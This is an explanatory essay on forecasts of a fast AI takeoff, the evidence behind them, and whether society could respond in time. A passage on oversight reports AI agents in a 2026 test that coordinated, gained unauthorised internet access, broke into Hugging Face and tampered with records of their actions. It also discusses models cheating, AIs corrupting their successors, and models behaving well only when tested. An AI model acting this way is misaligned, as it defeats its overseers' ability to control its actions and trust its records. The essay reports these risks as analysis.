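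Finally, the forecasters adjust the model's results by judgement. In August, one of them, Brendan Halstead, got a chance of nearly 90% from the model that an Automated Coder would exist by January 2035, and lowered it to 80% to allow for problems nobody had thought of. All the group's forecasts now assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, with no deliberate slowdown.

### Why the dates moved

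*AI 2027* described a faster timeline than its co-authors expected even when they published it. Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028. The other co-authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

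At the end of December 2025 the group published a new model that gave later dates. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. The delay came mostly from a change in the modelling rather than from especially poor AI performance. The group now expected AI to speed up research less than they had previously assumed before it could do all the coding.

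Three months later the dates moved earlier, this time because of evidence from new AI systems. Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 all kept to the fast trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland shortened his to four and a half. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one. With his old values, the steady-doubling calculation would have given late 2031 instead of September 2029. Kokotajlo's median moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030.

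The August update changed little. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

Then METR published its assessment. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, which put the company about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. On 10 November all the authors forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They reached that view after trying several methods:

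| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained from each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

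These dates are close together, but they share much of their evidence. Almost every method starts from METR's estimate, Anthropic's data or what its staff say about themselves. If Anthropic's acceleration was nearer 1.3, the low end of METR's range, then AI's part was only about 1.2, and much of the surprise disappears.

The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from running a model that had just failed badly and keeping only the few runs that happened to fit. Those runs may fit for the wrong reasons. Adding a requirement of a 1.2-fold acceleration in May moved the date later. The paper describes its attempt to find out what went wrong with the model as highly preliminary.

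### From doubled progress to superintelligence within a year

Ajeya Cotra reached a similar conclusion with a much simpler argument. She thinks that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, researchers there may now do in a month what used to take a year. If this acceleration compounds, she writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

A simple calculation shows where that year could come from. Suppose ten years of progress at the old pace would be enough for superintelligence, and the pace starts at twice the old one and doubles with every year's worth of progress. The first year's worth then takes six months, the second takes three months, the third takes six weeks, and all ten take almost exactly a year.

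Both assumptions are only illustrative, and the second matters a great deal:

| Progress needed to double the pace again, in years at the old pace | Time to make ten years of progress |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months |
| 2 | 23 months |
| 5 | 45 months |
| The pace never doubles again | 60 months |

The evidence doesn't show which row is right. Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in the year that METR measured, which fits the second row at least as well as the first. The last row is also possible, because a single jump to a faster but steady pace would produce much the same data.

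There are other reasons to discount the one-year figure. Easy ideas would run out faster, and companies can't double their supply of chips for experiments every few months. In the fastest case, the tenth year's worth of progress would take about nine hours, but training a frontier model takes weeks or months.

If no year's worth of progress could take less than a month, the total in the first row would rise only from 12 months to about 17 and a half, so that last objection is weaker than it looks. Even if the pace never doubled again, Anthropic would make ten years of progress at its old rate by late 2031. The extrapolation is therefore a poor reason to expect superintelligence in 2027, but the acceleration already measured would matter a lot within ten years if it lasted. But METR's figure covers only well-specified tasks at one company.

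### Forecasts of different milestones

Paul Christiano thinks there is a reasonable chance that within a year developers will produce AI that people would have very little chance of controlling (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). His forecast is notable because he was the leading gradualist in earlier debates about takeoff. He now heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself.

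Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel changed his mind over about three months because of the speed of AI's progress in mathematics and the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI about their own research.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that people should expect AI sooner but worries that some are overreacting. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down.

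Kokotajlo debated the question with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg have also made forecasts. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. Legg sets a lower bar with "Minimal AGI", which is roughly an AI that can do the thinking an ordinary person can. Sentinel, a group of forecasters that watches for large-scale risks, also moved its date, as Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

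| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | October | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | 13 November | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano | 16 November | AI much better than people at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year |
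| Mowshowitz | 18 November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Sentinel | November | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| Legg | 25 November | Minimal AGI | Provisionally 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November | Full automation of AI research | Slightly over 50% in 2027 |
| Erdil | 27 November | Software-driven intelligence explosion | 10–20% within three years |

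These forecasts are about different events. Only Erdil's row is directly about a fast takeoff, or explosion, which he describes as something like ten years of progress in six months from a fixed stock of chips. He puts Kokotajlo's figure for this at over 50%. Legg's 65% and Erdil's 10–20% could both be right, since AI might match an ordinary person in most kinds of thinking in 2027 without setting off an explosion. Christiano's forecast implies very fast progress, because AI in November 2026 was still far from doing almost everything better than people.

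Several of the forecasts are also conditional. Christiano's one-in-three estimate applies only if developers don't slow down, and the AI Futures Project makes the same assumption.

### Why some expect no fast takeoff

Erdil doubts that AI can keep improving AI for long on the same chips and roughly the same data, though he doesn't deny that it can help. An explosion would require AI systems to make many tenfold improvements in how efficiently they use those resources before the gains ran out. He thinks the evidence is too weak for anyone to be confident of that. His median date for full automation is 2040, which suggests he expects AI to need much more than a burst of better software.

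Erdil's view is still not very reassuring. He and Kokotajlo agreed that a 10–20% chance of a fast takeoff calls for much the same seriousness as a chance of over 50%. Naam, who thinks the feedback loop is several times too weak to sustain itself, also expects extremely fast progress.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives the best account of what a wider group of researchers thinks. It draws on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Sixteen gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limits on compute and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that nobody can reliably recognise an idea that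 will transform a field before it does so, which would make it hard to train AI to have such ideas.

Some doubts were about the word "explosion". A researcher at a leading AI company objected that people talk as if recursive self-improvement will suddenly begin one day, when it is already happening gradually. Gradual improvement now is compatible with very fast progress later. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

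People at the AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. Company researchers said that, from inside the companies, they had watched earlier objections fail. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises about AI and to companies' need to impress investors. Each group also has social reasons for its view. Researchers who believe in fast progress are more likely to join the companies, and one PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

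The interviews are older than most of the evidence from 2026, so some of those researchers have probably changed their minds. Sceptics still had arguments in November. When Patel published his forecast, a reader who used AI at work every day replied that he was seeing nothing like it. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) grants that current models are less productive because they learn poorly on the job. But this is a stronger objection to the idea that AI will soon take over office work than to a takeoff, which could begin inside a few companies while most offices changed little.

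### What the larger surveys found

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers forecasts from April and May 2026. It set a demanding standard for AGI. The AI must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks.

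The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming they did agree, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together, these figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039, and less by 2036. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

This differs greatly from the forecasts of November 2026, but the questions are different too. A company could have AI that does all its research long before anyone sells a product that beats 90% of lawyers, teachers and accountants. The panel also answered before METR's assessment and before AI solved a mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize.

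An earlier survey of the panel came closer to asking about a takeoff. It described a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which, among other things, AI would compress years of research into days or weeks. On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to say at the end of 2030 that this scenario matched reality best. The Institute reported this as a 23% chance of the scenario, then corrected the wording after critics pointed out that it had asked experts to predict the panel's answers.

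The wording of a question can change the answer by decades. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) questioned 2,778 AI researchers. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than people, without help, by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The gap of almost 70 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view, and that nobody should treat either date as a careful forecast.

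A later survey in the same series, from December 2024, covered more than 1,000 researchers. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem on the scale of those with million-dollar prizes in about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026.

### Two chances to multiply

The chance of a fast takeoff by 2036 is the chance that AI takes over nearly all AI research early enough, multiplied by the chance that progress then accelerates sharply.

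Someone who expects rapid progress might give automated research a 90% chance by 2036 and, if that happens, a fast takeoff a 60% chance, which makes 54% overall. A sceptic might choose 50% and 10%, which makes 5%. These numbers are invented, but both pairs are reasonable given the forecasts above. Kokotajlo thinks full automation is slightly more likely than not in 2027 and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Erdil doubts the acceleration, and his median for full automation is after 2036.

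The chance of acceleration accounts for most of the difference between the two results. Raising the sceptic's 10% chance of acceleration to 60% would raise the answer from 5% to 30%, while raising the 50% to 90% would raise it only to 9%. Knowing whether scarce compute holds back AI researchers would therefore help more with this question than forecasts of when AI will do AI research, which get most of the public attention.

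The likelihood also depends on how fast a takeoff has to be to count as fast. Forethought's simulation gave a 57% chance of at least three years of progress in the first year after full automation, and an 18% chance of at least ten. If automation by 2036 is 70% likely, the chance of a takeoff by then is about 40% using the three-year threshold and 13% using the ten-year one. Both figures should be slightly lower, because AI might take over research too late in 2036 for a takeoff to happen by the end of the year.

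A probability between about 10% and 40% is easier to defend than a very low or very high one. Putting it below 5% requires confidence either that AI will still be unable to do AI research in ten years, which is hard to justify on the evidence of 2026, or that the feedback from AI research to better AI will be weak. Putting it well above 50% requires confidence that the returns to research will stay high and that labour can replace compute, which existing estimates don't support.

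### How small annual chances add up

People often judge a risk by how likely it is to happen soon. If the chance in any one year is p, the chance that it happens at least once in ten years is:

1 − (1 − p)^10

If the chance of a fast takeoff is 2% every year, the chance of one within ten years is about 18%. At 5% a year it is about 40%, and at 10% about 65%. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely in any single year may therefore still have to accept a substantial chance of one by 2036.

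Erdil's 10–20% within three years is roughly 3.5–7% a year. If that annual chance stayed the same, the chance over ten years would be 30–52%. A forecaster who sounds sceptical about the next three years could therefore be close to even odds over the decade.

However, the annual chance probably won't stay the same. It could rise as AI takes over more of the research, or fall if AI did all the research for a few years and progress still didn't accelerate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a fast takeoff is impossible, and a 10% chance of one each year if it is possible. The chance in the first year is 5%, but the chance over ten years is 33%, not the 40% that a constant 5% a year would give, because each year without a takeoff is evidence that one can't happen. The ten-year estimate therefore depends on whether the uncertainty is mostly about when a takeoff will happen or about whether it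 can happen at all.

### How far to trust the forecasts

Most of the forecasters who made headlines in November 2026 have worked on AI risk for years, or interview and read people who have. They know more about it than most people, but few people would spend years on a subject they thought unimportant. The same selection problem affected the interviews by Field and colleagues, who invited 182 researchers and interviewed only the 25 who agreed.

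The forecasts are not independent either. METR's assessment was the largest single influence on the AI Futures Project's new dates and features prominently in Patel's essay. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's post before she published it. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write his essay. If METR's estimate is too high, several forecasts will be wrong together.

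Frequent revision is a mixed sign. Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, and the AI Futures Project explains its changes unusually openly. But it moved its forecast dates later in December 2025, then earlier in spring 2026 and much earlier in November, so another large change in 2027 wouldn't be surprising. Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of that change, because if they expect to shorten a timeline next month, they should shorten it now. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the November revisions, arguing that AI companies had been describing faster research for months and people should have reacted before METR confirmed it.

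So far, people who expected fast progress have made the more accurate forecasts. Todd compared forecasts with results over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the general public had expected the slowest progress. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies somewhat overestimated it, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Kokotajlo also has a good record from before the present boom. In a 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, he correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and AI agents.

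The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has made similar errors. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so that score meant five correct answers, and a few lucky solutions would have changed it a lot.

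This record is a reason to give the fast forecasts more weight, but mostly in what they predict about AI's capabilities. None of these questions tested whether anyone can predict a takeoff, and no takeoff forecast has yet been proved right or wrong. Someone who correctly extends a steady trend in test scores may have no special skill at predicting when that trend will change.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best-known AI forecasters did well on technical questions and much worse on politics, international relations and culture, which increasingly affect how AI develops. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay fits that pattern, since its technical predictions mostly held up and its political ones mostly didn't. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so if companies or governments do slow it in 2027, the project's forecast for that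 year could fail without showing whether its technical reasoning was right.

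## Would society have time to respond?

A fast takeoff would leave very little time to respond to dangers that AI can create through software alone. Society would have more time to respond to dangers that require someone to build, ship or test something physical, but many of the best defences are physical too, so they would also take time.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) lists rapid transformation of society as a separate claim from self-improving AI and superintelligence. That claim needs its own evidence, because electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

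### The case for gradual change

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They divide a technology's path into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. People and firms then decide whether to adopt the products, and finally organisations, professions and laws change around them. Each stage can only happen so fast, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

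Factories' switch to electricity shows why the last stage takes so long. The first owners to install electric motors mostly used them to replace a central steam engine, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole building.

Many people can use a technology without using it much. In his World Bank talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan cited an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI tripled the speed of 3.5% of work, the workforce would get only about 2% more done. Those figures are old, but the distinction between how many people use AI and how much they rely on it still matters.

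*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives a similar example. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the reasoning model automatically, and use rose dramatically. The low use before GPT-5 is evidence that people change their habits slowly, but the rise afterward shows that a company can sometimes remove an obstacle to adoption with one product update.

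Other obstacles lie outside the product. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) discusses clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. Suppose a new drug takes five years to discover and seven to test and approve. If AI made discovery instantaneous, patients would still wait seven years, down from 12. Chan and colleagues mention similar delays, including the time needed to run scientific experiments and set up supply chains for specialised materials.

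AI also has to learn from the world it works in. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, contrasts Waymo's self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a game-playing program. Waymo needed about 20 years of development and field trials, while AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's trials had to be careful because a bad turn on a real road can kill someone, while a bad move in a practice game harms no one.

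The most recent evidence for gradual change comes from software. In September 2026, Narayanan pointed out that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. It is also unclear whether their customers are any better off. If AI has changed so little for users in the field where it is strongest, a better model seems unlikely to transform slower industries within months.

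### Where those delays don't apply

Most of these delays affect ordinary customers, not an AI company using its own model for research. The company can start as soon as the model works, without having to persuade buyers, retrain a profession or, in most places, get a regulator's permission.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra worries that companies will apply AI almost entirely to further AI research, so that the outside world notices little until very late and then a great deal at once. Narayanan disagrees, predicting that the effects outside the companies will be gradual whatever happens inside them.

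Narayanan and Cotra are partly answering different questions. Narayanan is asking when AI will have changed most work, which depends on cautious adopters such as hospitals and courts. Cotra is asking where the first disaster could happen, and that depends on the least cautious users, such as a criminal who won't wait for an industry standard before using AI to break into a bank. They could both be right, in which case the first catastrophe would come long before most of the benefits.

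*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that AI companies have strong incentives to get their systems adopted across the economy, and that faster research doesn't by itself remove the obstacles to deployment. A company that needs revenue to pay for chips has to keep some of its attention on customers, which limits how far it can focus on internal research. But if investors are willing to wait a few years for revenue, that might be long enough for a takeoff.

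*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that people have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers, and that slow change can still be unlike anything past technologies caused. The second objection is good, since a society could take 20 years to hand its important decisions to machines and still regret it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view might be wrong, and say in a footnote to their guide that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, likewise defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. Both authors still think the main bottlenecks lie outside AI, so AI could not remove them by redesigning itself. Their concession matters because the question here is what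 would happen if AI did start to improve itself very quickly, and their evidence comes from technologies that did not improve themselves in this way.

Cotra asked Narayanan what would change his mind. Suppose outsiders could see into AI companies and found AI systems rapidly gaining authority over broad areas of work, running teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be very strong evidence that the rest of the world might feel the effects suddenly. Anthropic estimated that by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of its research and development work. This partly fits that scenario, but people still supervised the work, and Narayanan warned against reading the figures as a sign that an intelligence explosion was near.

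### Chips, factories and robots

The outside world might also speed up. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two kinds of explosion besides the software-driven one. In an AI-technology explosion, AI also improves chip design, so each new factory line produces more computing power. In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also take over chip production, including the factories and much of the industry that supplies them.

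Forethought expects the two kinds of takeoff that involve hardware to start more gradually, because people have to build things before the next round can begin. They could still become very fast later, and could happen even if the software loop stalled. AI already helps design chips, so a version of the hardware loop exists today.

A hardware explosion would give society much more warning. Chip factories and power stations are hard to hide, and building them involves many companies and several countries, any of which could object. Forethought thinks a full-stack explosion would spread power widely for the same reason, while a software-driven one would tend to concentrate it in one company or country. But the software explosion could come first, and the AI it produced could then help plan the factories.

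### Viruses and vaccines

Ord thinks a takeoff would speed up the processes that create risk more than the ones that reduce it, such as safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to understand what is happening. Speed would not be dangerous in itself if everything sped up equally, because a society that had ten times as many problems but solved each one ten times as fast would be no worse off.

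The clearest example is in biology. As Chan and colleagues point out, AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself. Someone has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to people one at a time.

A hypothetical example illustrates how large this effect could be. Suppose that today an attacker and a defender would each need 12 months. The attacker needs 11 months for research and one for physical work, while the defender needs four months for research and eight for manufacturing and delivery. If AI makes the research ten times faster and leaves the physical work unchanged, the attacker needs about two months and the defender more than eight. The defence now arrives about six months after the threat, even though AI sped up both sides' research equally.

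The COVID-19 pandemic suggests that these proportions are plausible for the defender. Moderna designed its vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The first people outside a trial received a COVID-19 vaccine in Britain that December, and at the end of 2021 about half the world's population had still not had a full course. Faster design could have saved almost none of that time. Attackers face physical bottlenecks too, since making a dangerous virus takes materials and laboratory skill. This is the best reason to think the comparison overstates the danger.

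In the debate with Cotra, Narayanan said that the world is in a terrible position on pandemics even without AI. He would rather fund controls such as screening the materials needed for synthesis than pause AI development. But he could imagine supporting some version of a pause if a trial showed that AI could guide novices through making smallpox.

In computer security, attackers and defenders both work mostly at the speed of software. An AI can find a weakness in a program for the program's owner as easily as for an attacker, and a repair can reach millions of machines in a day. Narayanan thinks defenders are in a fairly good position. But many organisations, such as a hospital with old equipment and two technicians, are slow to install repairs because someone has to approve the change, test it and take a system offline. Chan and colleagues therefore expect some friction for defenders even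 in computer security.

The order in which abilities arrive also matters. If AI could help with biological weapons a year before developers had reliable safeguards against misuse, that year would be dangerous even if the safeguards later worked perfectly.

### When people can no longer follow the research

AI companies now learn a lot about their models by accident. A researcher reading through a failed experiment notices that the model cheated, or an engineer reviewing code finds something odd. If AI ran the experiments and wrote up the results, people would have fewer chances to notice such things. After a few years, they would also have less of the expertise needed to recognise a problem. A company could use other AI systems to do the checking, but nobody yet knows how to make that reliable. Chan and colleagues say recent generations of models have become harder to oversee.

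The two camps are closer on this point than their titles suggest. Narayanan thinks the need for human involvement is good because it gives people regular opportunities to stay in control, and he thinks this balance could break down if AI ran the whole research process. He quotes OpenAI's warning that careless self-improvement could result in "humans losing practical control over AI development". Kapoor and co-authors from both camps (2025) agreed in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* that unmonitored recursive self-improvement should be prevented.

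An AI with a hidden flaw could also pass it on to its successors. Models already write training code, produce training data and grade other models' answers, all of which affect how the next model behaves. Suppose people typically take six months to notice a certain kind of flaw. A company that trains one new generation a year will usually find it before the successor is ready. If the company trains one a month, the flaw will have passed through six generations by the time people notice it, and they will have to trace its origin back through six systems built largely by AI. Ord also raises the possibility that one AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

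There is no public example of deliberate corruption on that scale, but AI agents have broken out of an environment meant to contain them. In 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. The agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions. The incident doesn't show that they had any long-term plan, and investigators reconstructed it afterwards. But tampering with records would make problems hard to trace in a research process that moved ten times faster.

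Larger jumps between models would weaken a different protection, one that Narayanan favours and compares to an immune system. If weak models cause small problems first, people can develop defences and strengthen them as the models improve. He criticises safety measures that hold everything back until they fail all at once. A fast takeoff could have the same effect by skipping the moderately powerful models, so even someone who prefers Narayanan's approach has a reason to want small steps.

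### What a three-month lead would be worth

Suppose one company is three months ahead of its closest rival. If both follow the same path but the leader has reached the part where progress is ten times faster, that lead equals two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Ord thinks this widening gap would make it more likely that the winner takes everything.

The gap would close when the leader's progress slowed, since the rival would reach the same level three months later. The lead is therefore decisive only if the leader can use it to do something lasting. The physical delays that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise are reassuring here, because nobody can build an army or a chip industry in three months. But in that time a government might still break into a rival's military networks, or a company might gain power over officials who had come to depend on its systems.

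Chan and colleagues describe several ways this could weaken checks on power. A state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Rivals who feared this might threaten to attack first, so the expectation of a takeoff could cause a conflict even if the lead turned out to be useless. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests.

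Over a longer period, the most worrying change may be that governments need fewer people. Someone who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. If AI did those jobs, far fewer people could refuse. Replacing them would probably take years, since governments adopt technology slowly. A country could also, in principle, require its AI systems to obey the law.

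The spread of AI to other companies would limit any one leader's advantage. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If progress were ten times faster and the delay stayed at four months, the public would be behind by more than three years of progress at today's pace. Shortening the delay would help preserve checks on power, but it would also give attackers better tools sooner.

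### How long responses take

The usual way to compare the speed of AI progress with the speed of society's response is to take something people have already done and estimate how much AI progress would have happened in the time it took. At ten times today's pace, a year of progress would take about five weeks.

METR needed 11 weeks to assess Anthropic, even with the company's cooperation. California's 2025 law on frontier AI took effect about a year after it was introduced, but the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The European Union's AI Act entered into force more than three years after it was first proposed, and most of its obligations applied only later.

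| Response | Time it took | Progress in that time at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | 11 weeks | 2 years |
| First COVID-19 vaccine, from genetic sequence to public use | 11 months | 9 years |
| California's law on frontier AI | 12 months | 10 years |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 33 years |

The last figure is too large to take literally, because the takeoff would probably be over by then. Forethought thinks software has 6 to 16 years of progress left, which would take 7 to 19 months at a steady tenfold pace. A parliament that started on the first day of the takeoff and moved as quickly as the EU did would finish at least 20 months after the software stopped improving.

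Tests would have a similar problem. A dangerous ability that is two years away at today's pace would arrive in about ten weeks, less than the 11 weeks METR took to test one model. If a company produced a better model every month, it would already have two newer ones by the time such a test ended.

Governments would have a better chance of responding if AI progress sped up less. At twice today's pace, AI would make what is now two years' worth of progress in the time the California law took, and six and a half years' worth in the time the EU's law took. Those delays are uncomfortable, but governments have coped with worse. Most of the argument about lead times therefore depends on whether progress accelerates to well over twice today's pace.

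Institutions can also move much faster in an emergency. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Act on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. The government could act this quickly partly because officials had drafted emergency powers for an influenza pandemic years before. Most of the delay in making a law comes from working out what it should contain and getting enough people to agree, and officials can do much of that in advance.

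These comparisons measure progress inside the laboratories, and the harm would come somewhat later. For example, once a model could design a new weapon, producing it would still take time. Chan and colleagues also think AI might become superhuman in a few areas, such as mathematics and cybersecurity, long before it did so in general. Both would give people more time to respond, perhaps months or even years. But the extra time would help only if people knew what was happening, and a company might not tell them.

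### What faster progress would bring

Anyone arguing that speed is dangerous also has to count what people lose by going slowly. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If a treatment reached everyone who needed it and prevented a tenth of those deaths, having it five years earlier would save about five million lives. Anthropic expects AI that can build itself to bring enormous benefits in science and healthcare. Chan and colleagues think a takeoff could bring some benefits forward by years or decades, including medical cures and a way to manufacture goods atom by atom.

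The economic gains could be just as large. An economy that grows at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, while one that grows at 7% doubles in about ten. In a poor country, people who are now middle-aged might live to see reliable electricity or a decent hospital only at the faster rate.

Much of this may not arrive early, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give. If drug trials still take seven years, a burst of discoveries in 2030 won't cure many people before 2037. Kapoor and colleagues say this should be the start of the discussion, and that researchers should look for ways to make trials faster and more efficient. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that some gains cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce ten times as many documents, neither gains an advantage and the judge has more to read.

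Extra speed is also less attractive because its benefits would arrive eventually, while losing control of AI would harm everyone permanently. The current pace of progress would in time deliver the benefits that Chan and colleagues describe. A slower takeoff would delay them, and the people who died waiting would be a permanent loss, though not one that fell on everyone. A person who thinks the risk of losing control is tiny should want to go fast, but a person who thinks it is large should be willing to wait some years for the benefits.

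### Would AI help defenders enough?

The most hopeful possibility is that AI also speeds up the response. It could do safety research, help officials draft and check rules, and explain complicated decisions to the people making them. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI helped people find common ground in political discussions. More speculatively, they suggest that AI could help develop brain-computer interfaces that let people think and coordinate faster.

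The best evidence so far comes from safety research, where the agents that Chen and colleagues tested beat experienced researchers' ideas on seven problems, though people had chosen the problems and worked out how to score them. Capabilities research has many goals that a computer can score, such as a model's loss or the speed of its code. Some of the most important questions in safety are harder to score, because a model that behaves well whenever someone is testing it gets a perfect score even if it behaves badly the rest of the time. If AI mainly speeds up work that is easy to score, it will probably help capabilities more than safety, at least at first.

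There is surprisingly little direct measurement of the balance between attack and defence in computer security. Narayanan's favourite example is the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016. In this competition, run by the American military research agency DARPA, automated systems attacked one another and defended themselves in real time. A later DARPA competition tested whether AI could find and repair software flaws, but the systems didn't have to defend against live opponents. Regular contests between the best attacking and defending systems would show whether the balance was changing, and would cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

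There is even less evidence about governments. It would be simple to give officials an AI assistant, but AI can speed up drafting much more easily than it can speed up political agreement. A minister who receives a good analysis in an hour may still need six months to win over a coalition partner.

How AI companies use their own systems might matter more than any of this. If AI gave a company the equivalent of a million extra researchers, the company could assign half of them to safety, and the balance would be very different from what past experience suggests. Nobody outside the companies knows what share they would choose, and Anthropic dropped the check that might have given METR some indication.

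## Does an uncertain risk justify action now?

Even a modest chance of a fast takeoff justifies preparations that take few resources and would be useful anyway. Halting AI development for several years would be justified only by a much higher chance, or by good evidence that the halt would work. The answer also depends on how much harm a takeoff would do, how much of that harm a measure would prevent, and what people would lose from the measure if no takeoff came.

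### An example with two measures

Let p be the chance of a fast takeoff, and H the average harm from one if nobody prepares, allowing for the possibility that it turns out well. A measure prevents a share s of that harm and costs C. It may also bring a benefit B whether or not a takeoff happens. On average, the measure is worth:

p × H × s + B − C

It is therefore worth taking if p is greater than:

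(C − B) / (H × s)

This table compares two measures, using invented numbers and an H of 1,000:

| | Reporting and outside audits | Halting frontier development for several years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 2 | 100 |
| Benefit even without a takeoff | 1.5 | 0 |
| Share of the harm prevented | 2% | 40% |
| Net value if a takeoff is 5% likely | +0.5 | −80 |
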